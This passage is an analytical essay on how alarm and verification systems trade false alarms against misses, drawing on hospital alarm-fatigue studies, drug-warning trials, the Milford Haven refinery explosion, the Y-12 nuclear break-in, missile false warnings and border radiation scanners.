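Planting test incidents with known answers is a quicker way to measure whether a layer still works. Airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices it. Similarly, a security team can run a harmless simulated attack, and a guard can climb a fence to test whether the resulting alarm is handled correctly.

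Even a few tests a day can reveal a serious failure in a verification check. Suppose a team plants ten simulated incidents a day among the alarms sent to a check that should pass 90% of real incidents. A working check will miss five or more of the ten only about once in 600 days. If its hit rate has dropped to 50%, it will miss at least five on 62% of days, so the team will probably notice within two days. Ten tests add little work to the 285 alarms that analysts already receive. They may also help analysts stay alert when real incidents are rare, since people who find something now and then have more reason to keep looking.

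What a test measures depends on where it enters the system. A fake alarm inserted just before the second check can show that the check works, but not that the sensor works or that anyone responds. Testing the sensor, camera and guards together requires someone to climb the fence. The people and models being tested must not be able to recognise the test, but anyone who could order a costly response needs to know it is a test before they do so.

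Planted alarms can't measure how well a system finds types of attack that the testers didn't think to plant. Canale's complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of other types.

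## Does cutting the number of alarms improve response?

Hospitals have cut alarms by between a quarter and almost three quarters, but few studies measured whether staff then responded faster, and their results conflict. The best evidence that fewer alarms improve response comes from a randomised trial in intensive care, where doctors gave fewer dangerous drug combinations after the hospitals switched off unimportant drug warnings. Refineries and chemical plants also set limits on how many alarms one operator should receive, but these limits are based more on experience than on experiments.

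### Removing alarms at their source

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes a children's unit that changed its heart and breathing rate limits by about 15%, which cut alarms needing no action by up to 43%. But widening the limits for every patient also means that some real problems will trigger an alarm later or not at all.

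Setting limits for each patient can do better. Someone with chronic lung disease may normally have a blood oxygen level that would be worrying in other people, and a standard limit would set off the alarm all day. Lowering the limit for that patient removes those alarms without making monitors less sensitive for other patients. An engineer can likewise adjust the limit for a pump that has always run hot. Individual limits don't always reduce alarms, because some patients need tighter ones. One study in the same review found more alarms afterwards. Setting the limits also takes time, and Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not adjust alarms because of competing demands and alarm fatigue itself.

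Better sensors remove false alarms without changing any alarm limits. According to Relias Media's *Although Alarm Fatigue Remains a Problem, Some Progress Is Happening*, one intensive care unit significantly reduced its alarms by washing patients' chests, shaving them where necessary and applying new electrodes at the start of each shift. Software can also reject bad signals. Most of the 69 publications in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* focused on preventing technically false alarms. Preventing these does not reduce the many correct alarms that require no action.

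When one fault sets off many alarms, the system can merge them. If a pump stops, the operator needs an alarm for the pump, but not separate ones for low flow, low pressure and a falling tank level downstream. However, the merged alarm can hide a second fault that happens at the same time, such as a leak that also lowers the pressure.

Process industries go further and require every alarm to have a defined action. Under ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in industrial plants, an alarm must indicate a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers write down the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what happens if the operator does nothing. If there is nothing to do, the system logs the event without sounding an alarm. This removes many correct but useless alarms that better sensors would still trigger.

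### What a delay removes and what it risks

A monitor can also wait a few seconds before it sounds, and stay silent if the reading recovers. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a patient's blood oxygen drops below 90%. Over several days it raises 100 alarms, and in 10 of them the patient needs help. The hospital checks how long each dip lasted.

| Length of dip | False alarms | Real alarms |
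|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 50 | 0 |
| 5 to 15 seconds | 25 | 1 |
| 15 to 60 seconds | 10 | 3 |
| Over 60 seconds | 5 | 6 |

In this invented example, a 15-second delay leaves only 24 alarms, 9 of them real. Precision rises from 10% to 37.5%, with one miss. A delay can offer a better trade-off than a stricter threshold because waiting provides new evidence: a false reading caused by a moving hand usually ends by itself, while a real decline usually doesn't.

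The nine remaining alarms all sound 15 seconds later than before, so a hospital might delay its oxygen alarms but not the alarm for a stopped heart. A delay can also hide a problem that comes and goes. If a patient's oxygen repeatedly drops below the limit for 14 seconds, the timer restarts each time and the alarm never sounds. A monitor that added up the time below the limit over several minutes would catch this.

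### The Joint Commission's alert and its requirements

The Joint Commission's figure of 80 deaths comes from an alert about medical device alarms that it issued in April 2013. According to ECRI (2013), the Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and 5 in extra care or a longer stay. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of device problems contained 566 such deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, according to Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*. The Joint Commission's press release (2013) calls this a four-year period, but the dates span five and a half years.

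"Alarm-related" is a broader category than alarm fatigue, although these counts are often cited as deaths from alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists failures to respond, but also alarms that sound alike and default settings that nobody changed. It also states that such events are under-reported. The true number of deaths from alarm fatigue could therefore be lower or higher than 80.

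The Commission then made alarm management a National Patient Safety Goal for 2014, to be introduced in two phases. Hospitals first had to identify which alarms needed attention, as ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) explains. National Performance Goals replaced the safety goals on 1 January 2026 without adding any requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

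The alarm requirement is still in force under the new name. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require hospitals to identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether an alarm adds needlessly to noise and fatigue. Hospitals must also have written policies on suitable settings, who may change an alarm or turn it off, and how staff monitor and respond to alarms. The goals set no maximum number of alarms and no required response time, so a hospital can comply without showing that anyone responds faster. Deaths reported to the Commission can't show whether the requirement has worked, because reporting is voluntary.

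### Studies that counted alarms

Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, found 17 studies of attempts to reduce or prevent alarm fatigue in intensive care. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested a training course for nurses, not the removal of alarms. The review reports less alarm fatigue in 12 of the 17 studies, but the reduction was statistically significant in only three. The figure of 12 overstates the evidence, because only eight studies measured alarm fatigue directly. At least four of the 12 must have measured something else, such as the number of alarms. The number of alarms went up in three studies.

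Nurses' opinions are a weak substitute for measuring how they respond to alarms. At a children's unit that Relias Media describes, staff halved the number of alarms and asked everyone to be quieter. Sound meters showed almost no change in noise, but nurses thought the unit was quieter and more pleasant. The researchers suggested that the nurses may have expected an improvement, or that fewer annoying sounds made the same volume easier to bear. The nurses' impressions don't show whether they reached patients sooner.

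Fewer alarms don't always improve nurses' experience. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* describes a transplant and cardiac unit in the United States that changed its default settings and trained its staff. Recorded alarms then fell by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but the study found no improvement in the nurses' alarm fatigue. Only 24 of the 39 nurses who answered the first survey completed the second, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

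Comparing alarms before and after an intervention can also mislead because the patients differ. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, alarms fell from 694 to 522 after nurses received training, and the false share dropped from 79.5% to 48.9%. Those percentages imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to about 262. Training nurses to manage alarms shouldn't make more patients deteriorate, so the second group was probably sicker, or the observers judged the alarms differently. Either difference may also explain some of the fall in false alarms.

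The strongest trial of alarm reduction avoided this problem by randomising whole wards. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues paired eight wards at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and tossed a coin to choose one from each pair. At the existing daily safety meetings on the four chosen wards, the researchers gave staff a list of up to four patients with the most alarms in the previous four hours, and staff discussed how to reduce those patients' alarms.

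The discussions did not measurably reduce alarms across the wards as a whole. Alarms per patient per day rose from 46 to 52 on the wards with discussions and from 77 to 85 on the others. After accounting for the trend, the estimated effect of the discussions was 2 fewer alarms per patient per day, with a confidence interval from 7 fewer to 6 more.

The results were much better for the patients whom staff discussed. Their alarms fell by 135 per day, compared with 38 for noisy patients whom staff did not discuss, a difference of 97. Alarms tend to fall after an unusually noisy morning whatever staff do, so without a comparison group the whole fall of 135 would have looked like an effect of the discussions. The difference of 97 is still less certain than the result for whole wards, because nobody randomised which patients staff discussed.

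Bonafide and colleagues attribute the weak result to how few patients staff discussed, only 0.85 per ward per day. The numbers support this. Each ward had about 17 patients, so preventing 97 alarms for each patient discussed would lower the ward average by about 5 alarms per patient per day. The trial was too small to distinguish a reduction of that size from no reduction.

The most common change was to stop monitoring the patient (32%), followed by monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised (24%). Only 5% of the changes were longer delays. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from reconsidering whether the child needed a monitor. None of the patients discussed had a cardiac arrest call afterwards, and reviewers judged that none of 26 calls to the hospital's rapid response team was related to the changes. These results are reassuring, but a few hundred patients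 are too few to rule out a rare death. The trial did not measure whether nurses responded faster to the remaining alarms.

### Studies that timed responses or counted harm

The main reason to doubt that fewer alarms are enough to improve response is a study at Harlem Hospital in New York that measured response times. According to Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017), staff changed the settings on heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators in the 20-bed intensive and coronary care units. Four months later, alarms had fallen from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times had not improved.

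Accounts of the study conflict on whether response times improved. In The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*, the presenter, Afua Kunadu, reported that they had worsened and suggested that clinicians may need years to unlearn the habit of ignoring alarms. HealthExec, however, quotes the researchers as writing that both the frequency of alarms and the response time "decreased significantly", which would mean that clinicians responded faster.

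Even the presenter's version would not show that removing alarms is useless, because the study took place at one hospital without a comparison group, and the researchers watched for only 20 minutes at a time. The average response time can also rise without anyone slowing down. If nurses used to silence pointless pump alarms within seconds because they were standing next to the pump, removing those alarms takes the fastest responses out of the average. A fair test would compare response times for the same kind of serious alarm before and after the reduction.

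Still, Kunadu's explanation is plausible, since nurses who rarely respond have little chance to notice that the alarms have improved. A hospital could help by telling staff how many of last week's alarms were real.

In a more recent study, *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul for 15 days. Response times fell by 15% to 23%, for example from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds for medium-priority alarms. Repeated alarms fell by only 8% to 10%, so the faster responses were probably due mostly to the reminder itself, or to the attention from researchers, rather than to fewer alarms.

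This is weak evidence too. The researchers compared one unit with three others, where nurses were much slower at the start, averaging 56.5 seconds to respond to the same type of alarm. Several of the comparison group's averages, including that 56.5 seconds, were also identical before and after to the last decimal, which would be very unlikely in two separate 24-hour observations.

There is even less evidence about harm to patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* found that studies rarely measured patient outcomes, and that none of the studies it covered was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence does not show that combining several measures works better than using one.

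Some studies of new monitoring systems did measure harm. A table in *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards* includes a 2010 study by Taenzer, in which 0.12% of patients with continuous monitoring had a serious adverse event, compared with 0.34% of those without. The system raised about 4 alerts per patient per day, compared with 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the San Francisco intensive care units, although the intensive care patients were much sicker. A system with few alerts can apparently be useful, but Taenzer's study compared it with no continuous monitoring, so it can't show what happens when a hospital reduces the number of alarms from an existing system.

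### Milford Haven and limits on industrial alarms

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the disruption began, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Nobody died, but 26 people suffered minor injuries, and the damage cost about £48 million.

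The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds, and warnings of the real problem got lost among them. The investigators found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the displays did not help the operators see what was going wrong.

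The operators needed fewer alarms per fault, a clear indication of which alarms mattered, and an overview of the plant that would have shown liquid entering a vessel but not leaving it. More accurate sensors would not have solved the problem, because real disturbances set off many of the alarms.

The accident helped persuade the industry to limit the number of alarms. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide, EEMUA 191, that rates the average number of alarms an operator receives when the plant is running steadily.

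| Average rate | EEMUA 191's rating |
|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, has similar targets. About 150 alarms a day per operator position is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the maximum manageable. Both documents treat floods separately because a daily average can hide them. A plant with 10 alarms on an ordinary day and one burst of 275 in a month averages fewer than 20 a day. EEMUA 191 considers fewer than 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major disturbance manageable and more than 100 excessive. The operators at Milford Haven had about 250 in 10 minutes.

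The exact numbers deserve less confidence than their wide use suggests. Bransby and Jenkinson studied alarm systems at British plants for the Health and Safety Executive in 1998, and their work informed the EEMUA guide. A survey can show how many alarms operators receive and what they think of them, but not the alarm rate at which they start to miss real faults. ISA-18.2 describes its targets as approximate and dependent on the process and the operator's skill.

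The limits are at least consistent with the time that alarms take. An operator who needs five minutes to deal with each alarm could handle 288 in 24 hours, close to the standard's maximum of 300, with no time for anything else. A nurse position covering two beds in the San Francisco units would receive about 374 audible alarms a day. Many of those need only a glance, so the industrial limit doesn't transfer directly, but the nurse also has to wash, feed and medicate patients.

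### Drug warnings

When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it reacts badly with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless, because a doctor may already know about an interaction and have planned blood tests to watch for it. Nanji and colleagues studied warnings for American outpatients in 2014 and found that clinicians overrode about 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of those overrides appropriate, which means clinicians were dismissing good warnings as well as bad ones.

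Making the important warnings stand out seems to help. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital graded its warnings by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones, while the other presented them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%. The first hospital's software blocked those orders, which partly explains the 100%, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

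Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues ran a much stronger test in nine Dutch intensive care units, reported in *The Lancet* in 2024. All the units began with their usual warnings about drug interactions. At randomly assigned times, each unit switched off the warnings about combinations that experts considered low-risk in intensive care and kept the warnings about high-risk ones. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers found that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the low-risk warnings off.

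This trial is the clearest evidence that removing unimportant warnings can improve how people respond to the rest. It measured what patients received, not how many warnings appeared or how doctors felt about them. It did not show that fewer patients came to harm. The result also may not apply to bedside alarms, because a drug warning appears on the screen while the doctor is making the decision, whereas a nurse has to leave one patient to check on another.

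In 2008, van der Sijs and colleagues asked doctors at a Dutch hospital which frequently overridden warnings could safely be turned off, and the doctors could not agree on any for the whole hospital. A warning that is useless to a kidney specialist may give a surgeon new information. The intensive care trial avoided much of this disagreement by choosing warnings for one kind of unit, where staff watch patients closely and can catch many problems early.

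Hospitals can also force a response by making a warning almost impossible to override. Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010, using warnings about orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the blocking warnings, compared with 14% in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

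## How does nuclear security weigh false alarms against misses?

Nuclear sites tolerate many false alarms to avoid a miss, because an operator can usually check an alarm on camera within seconds. Missile warning is the opposite case, because a launch in response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Officers therefore look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor before they treat a warning as real. Radiation scanners at borders fall in between, since each false alarm delays a truck by some minutes. A sensitive setting is safe only if somebody checks the alarms quickly and properly, which guards at a US weapons plant with a reputation for excellent security failed to do in 2012.

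### Detect, assess, delay, respond

A nuclear site has to stop people from stealing its material or sabotaging its equipment. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, divides this job into detection, delay and response. Sensors along the perimeter detect an intruder. An operator in an alarm station then looks at a camera picture or sends a guard to find out what set off the sensor. This step, called assessment, is the site's verification layer. Fences, locked doors and thick walls slow intruders while an armed response force travels to stop them.

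US guidance does not count an alarm as a detection until someone has assessed it. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), training material from the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons plants, multiplies two probabilities:

$$P_D = P_S \times P_A$$

Here $P_S$ is the sensor's hit rate, and $P_A$ is the probability that the operator assesses the alarm correctly. If the sensors pick up 95% of intruders but the operator recognises 60% of those on the screen, the site detects 57%. The slides also list the nuisance alarm rate and assessment time as factors in detection, although neither appears in the product. Many nuisance alarms would presumably lower $P_A$, since an operator who expects to see a rabbit may look less carefully.

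Even a correct assessment can come too late. Aragon compares the intruders' timeline with that of the response force, which has to arrive before the intruders finish. In the invented example below, the intruders need 450 seconds from reaching the outer fence to complete their sabotage. The response force needs 240 seconds to reach them once the operator has confirmed the alarm.

| What the intruders are starting to do when a sensor first picks them up | Time they still need | Assessment takes 30 seconds | Assessment takes 2 minutes | Assessment takes 4 minutes |
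|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 450 s | In time | In time | Too late |
| Cut the inner fence | 390 s | In time | In time | Too late |
| Run to the building | 330 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Break through the door | 300 s | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Reach and sabotage the target | 120 s | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The critical detection point is the last place on the route where detection still leaves the response force enough time. If assessment takes 30 seconds, that point is the door. If it takes two minutes, the point moves out to the inner fence, and sensors at the door no longer help. If it takes four minutes, there is no such point, and the response force arrives too late however good the sensors are.

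The delay a barrier provides is useful only after a sensor has detected the intruders. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) states in a later set of slides, "There is no delay without detection". A wall that takes three minutes to break through adds nothing if the alarm sounds when the intruders are already on the other side. False alarms also use up time. If the operator is still checking an alarm caused by a rabbit when intruders reach another part of the perimeter, the operator will get to the real alarm late.

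### How much detection, and how many false alarms?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, publishes technical advice on fence sensors as NUREG-1959, which is not legally binding. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), as the document is titled, describes a common type of sensor that fills the strip of ground between two fences with microwaves. A receiver at the far end raises an alarm when the signal changes by more than a threshold. The sensor should detect anyone who weighs at least 35 kilograms, whether they walk, run, jump or crawl.

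Crawling is the best way to evade such a sensor. Sites are therefore advised to run 30 crawl tests in each perimeter zone, to show with 95% confidence that the sensor detects at least 90% of crawling intruders. The tests call for a person who weighs 35 kilograms, and few adults are that light, so most sites instead drag an aluminium ball 30 centimetres wide across the zone. The sensor responds to the ball much as it would to a small person lying flat.

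Thirty tests are only just enough for that claim. If the sensor detects all 30 crawls, a tester can be 95% confident that its hit rate is at least 90%. If it misses one, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is at least about 85%. A sensor with a true hit rate of 98% would detect all 30 crawls only about 55% of the time, so a sensor has to be much better than 90% to pass reliably. The result applies only to the kinds of movement the testers tried, in that day's weather.

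Bowen and colleagues give a design goal of no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. US nuclear guidance uses "false alarm" only for alarms that come from the equipment or have no apparent cause, and counts nuisance alarms separately.

Because the goal is set per zone, a site with a three-kilometre perimeter and 100-metre zones could meet it and still have 60 of these alarms a day across its 30 zones, or one every 24 minutes. That is well below the 150 a day rated very likely to be acceptable for one operator in the industrial standard ISA-18.2. But if intruders tried to cross the fence once in ten years, only about 1 alarm in 219,000 would be correct, and no realistic threshold could make most of them correct.

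The site can tolerate this because each alarm takes only 30 seconds to check. At 60 alarms a day, that is half an hour a day, or about 1,800 hours of an operator's time over ten years for each real intrusion. Answering every alarm is worthwhile if missing an intrusion would be worse than losing those hours, and for a building full of bomb material it clearly would be.

Sites can also remove the causes of nuisance alarms. According to Bowen and colleagues, a microwave sensor may react to the first seconds of hard rain, wind ripples on a puddle, an aluminium can or a rabbit-sized animal, but normally not to a mouse or a single bird. Gravel lets water drain away, while asphalt can cause more alarms because heavy rain bounces off it. Sites can use a daily log of nuisance alarms to identify sensors that need repair.

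The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft guide, repeats the goal of one false and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. It advises sites to collect data for the first year after installing a system and then set rates suited to their location. The draft would replace a 1997 version, which the commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* describes as technically out of date.

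The draft also recommends combining sensors that work in different ways, so that an intruder has to defeat both at once. This works only if either sensor can raise the alarm alone, which means more false alarms to check with cameras and guards.

Government weapons sites have separate guidance. The Department of Energy's *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016) rates how often alarms occur on a scale from 1 to 5.

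| Rating | Indoor alarms | Outdoor alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | One every 8 hours | One every hour |
| 2 (moderate) | One every 24 hours | One every 4 hours |
| 3 (fair) | One every 240 hours | One every 8 hours |
| 4 (good) | One every 2,400 hours | One every 24 hours |
| 5 (excellent) | One every 4,800 hours | One every 48 hours |

The standard leaves open whether a site should count alarms by sensor, by zone or by some other group. If it counts by zone, the NRC's goal of two alarms a day falls between fair and good. The rating counts false, nuisance and unexplained alarms together, on the grounds that any unplanned alarm without a threat behind it affects the operator's trust in the system. The standard also warns that operators who constantly deal with test alarms can become complacent, so a site can plant too many test incidents.

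### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They defaced its outer wall but did not get inside.

The sensors worked, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass. Another, at a post inside the building near where the activists came in, checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. The camera showed the activists breaking through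 the barriers, but the officer did not notice them.

The rules called for a fixed camera, partly because an intruder can see which way a moving camera is pointing and stay out of its view. But the fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Officers often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it.

When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The officers told the inspectors that workers often turned up unannounced in the dark, although site officials insisted such work needed advance approval. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed the activists only when they walked up to him to surrender. About 20 minutes had passed by then, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary by the watchdog group POGO.

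A more sensitive fence would not have helped, because $P_S$ was already high and $P_A$ was close to zero that night. Two months earlier, a Department of Energy review had found that the site's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The inspectors did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system.

The camera stayed broken for so long partly because Y-12 rated its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated its cameras as critical, and the Department required repairs of critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 changed its rating within a day of the break-in. Routine tests also checked only whether a device was sending a signal, so nobody knew how long one of its features had been out of order. The inspectors thought this feature would probably have revealed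 the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

While equipment was broken, the site relied on stopgaps such as sending an officer to look. That is slower than checking a camera, and it requires officers to be available. Under pressure to cut costs, the guard company had already ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced roving patrols. A different company maintained the cameras, so the guards could not order repairs. After the break-in, the government put both jobs under one contractor.

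A cry-wolf effect is plausible at Y-12, but the inquiry did not establish one, and the evidence that false alarms contributed to the failure is thinner than many accounts suggest. A senior headquarters official told the inspectors that heavy use of stopgaps, together with false alarms, "may have led to complacency", but that was one person's opinion after the event. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, later wrote that persistent false alarms had "schooled" staff to ignore the sensors, and POGO also wrote that staff ignored the alarms. But at least one officer did check, with the wrong camera, and missed what it showed. Broken equipment, confusion about the rules and the habit of expecting maintenance workers could explain much of the failure even if the guards still trusted their sensors.

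### New equipment and more alarms

Y-12 was already replacing its alarm system when the activists broke in. The new system, Argus, cost more than $50 million and was complete in 2013. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that the project had finished on time and within budget and had met all of its baseline requirements, but had made the operators' work harder.

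To stay within budget, the site had connected Argus to the old sensors and wiring cabinets. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it went into use. Between May 2012 and July 2014, they made up more than 35% of the alarms operators handled in an average month. Operators told the auditors these alarms repeatedly distracted them from their duties.

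Most of the other 65% were probably authorised alarms rather than real intrusions. The Department's 2016 standard has a separate category for these alarms, which staff set off during tests, maintenance and other approved activities. The audit didn't measure whether the alarms made operators respond more slowly or miss anything. It warned that prolonged high alarm rates could harm morale and that managers needed to guard against complacency, but it presented these as risks, not as problems the auditors had observed.

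Some of the trouble was avoidable. Parking lots and other irrelevant features cluttered the on-screen maps and slowed operators down, and places had different names than in the old system. By October 2011, before the changeover began, the list of problems had grown to almost 200, 36 of them critical to how the system worked. The project's managers put off fixing them until after the changeover, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. Nearly half of the significant problems remained when the auditors looked.

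The government agreed to replace the components that caused the most false alarms. A review for the site estimated that a complete fix would cost about $300 million, though officials told the auditors that the true cost was unknown. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how far the alarm rate has fallen since then, because nuclear sites keep security details confidential.

### Missile warning

An operator can check a fence alarm on a screen in half a minute, but a missile warning may force a president to decide within minutes whether to launch nuclear missiles that can't be recalled.

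On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Officers woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to phone the president when he learned that the warning was false. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system by mistake.

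Three more false warnings followed within two weeks in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Secretary of Defense to President Carter, traces all three to one component in NORAD's computers that combines streams of data. The warning on 28 May lasted six seconds, and staff immediately recognised it as an error. The one on 3 June lasted about 30 minutes. Technicians then changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again, but the new software did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, attributes the problem to a faulty chip and lax testing, and adds that false events had not stopped.

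These warnings all came from faults in the computers that handled the data, not from the satellites or radars, so officers could identify them as false by checking whether the sensor stations had detected any missiles. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines before officers were sure that no missiles were coming. Starting engines is a sensible response to weak evidence, because crews can shut them down again.

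Repeated false warnings also worried officials at the time. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, who wrote after the 1979 error that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He may have meant that officials were too relaxed about fixing the faults, not that they had become slow to react to warnings.

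In the best-known Soviet case, on 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that a real attack would have involved far more missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames. Much of the story rests on Petrov's own account, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had passed the warning on as real.

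Petrov's distrust of the alarm may have prevented a catastrophe, though the same distrust in a nurse would be called a cry-wolf effect. Under the cost rule, anyone who thinks a mistaken launch is far worse than failing to answer a real attack should be nearly certain of an attack before launching. Real attacks are also so rare that one sensor can hardly ever provide enough evidence.

Suppose two warning systems each give one false warning a year and would certainly detect a real attack, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. These numbers are invented. After a warning from one system, before anyone has checked the other, the probability of a real attack is about 0.04%. If both systems give a warning within the same half hour and their false warnings are unrelated, the probability is about 86%. But if just one false warning in a hundred comes from a fault that affects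 both systems, the probability falls to about 3.5%.

To avoid acting on a false missile warning, the United States compares two physically different kinds of evidence, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later track the objects in flight. Officers treat an attack as confirmed only when both systems detect it, so sunlight on clouds, which doesn't affect radar, can't by itself produce a confirmed attack. Nuclear sites also combine different sensors, but either one can raise the alarm, because a miss there is worse than a false alarm.

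Even different sensors can share a fault if their data pass through the same computer, as the errors of 1979 and 1980 showed. Confirmation also takes time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and radars can't detect it until it rises above their horizon. Waiting for radar confirmation uses up much of the time a president has to decide. A country can wait if some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive an attack, because it could still respond afterwards. A miss would then do less harm, so the country can require stronger evidence before launching.

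The United States still relies on infrared satellites and ground radars, and has been developing new satellites. Governments rarely publish how often their systems give false warnings, so the errors of more than 40 years ago are still among the best documented.

### Radiation scanners at borders

At American seaports and land crossings, trucks drive slowly between pillars that measure radiation. These scanners are meant to detect smuggled nuclear or radioactive material, but harmless cargo causes most of the alarms. Cat litter, ceramic tiles, granite, fertiliser and bananas are slightly radioactive, and so are patients who have recently had certain medical scans or treatments. Alarms from these sources are called nuisance alarms, because the scanner has correctly measured radiation but the source is harmless.

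Most scanners use large sheets of plastic that are cheap and sensitive but distinguish poorly between radioactive substances. After an alarm, customs officers therefore send the truck to a separate area, scan it again and identify the substance with a hand-held device that measures the energy of its gamma rays. They can also compare the result with the shipping papers, and consult scientists if they are still unsure.

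The scanner's threshold determines how many containers officers have to check. If a port handles 5,000 containers a day, 1% of them set off the scanner, and each check takes 15 minutes, officers spend 12.5 hours a day on checks. If the port lowers the threshold to find weaker sources and 5% of containers set off the scanner, the checks take 62.5 hours a day and containers start to queue. A false alarm at a port is far less serious than a mistaken missile launch, but it takes much more work than a glance at a fence camera, and importers bear part of the cost.

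Lowering the alarm threshold may not catch the most dangerous cargo. Highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and a smuggler can block much of it with lead. X-ray scanners help because they show dense metal where there shouldn't be any. A radiation scanner's hit rate therefore means little unless the specification also states the type and amount of material, the shielding, the speed of the truck, the distance between the pillars, the natural background radiation and the acceptable false alarm rate.

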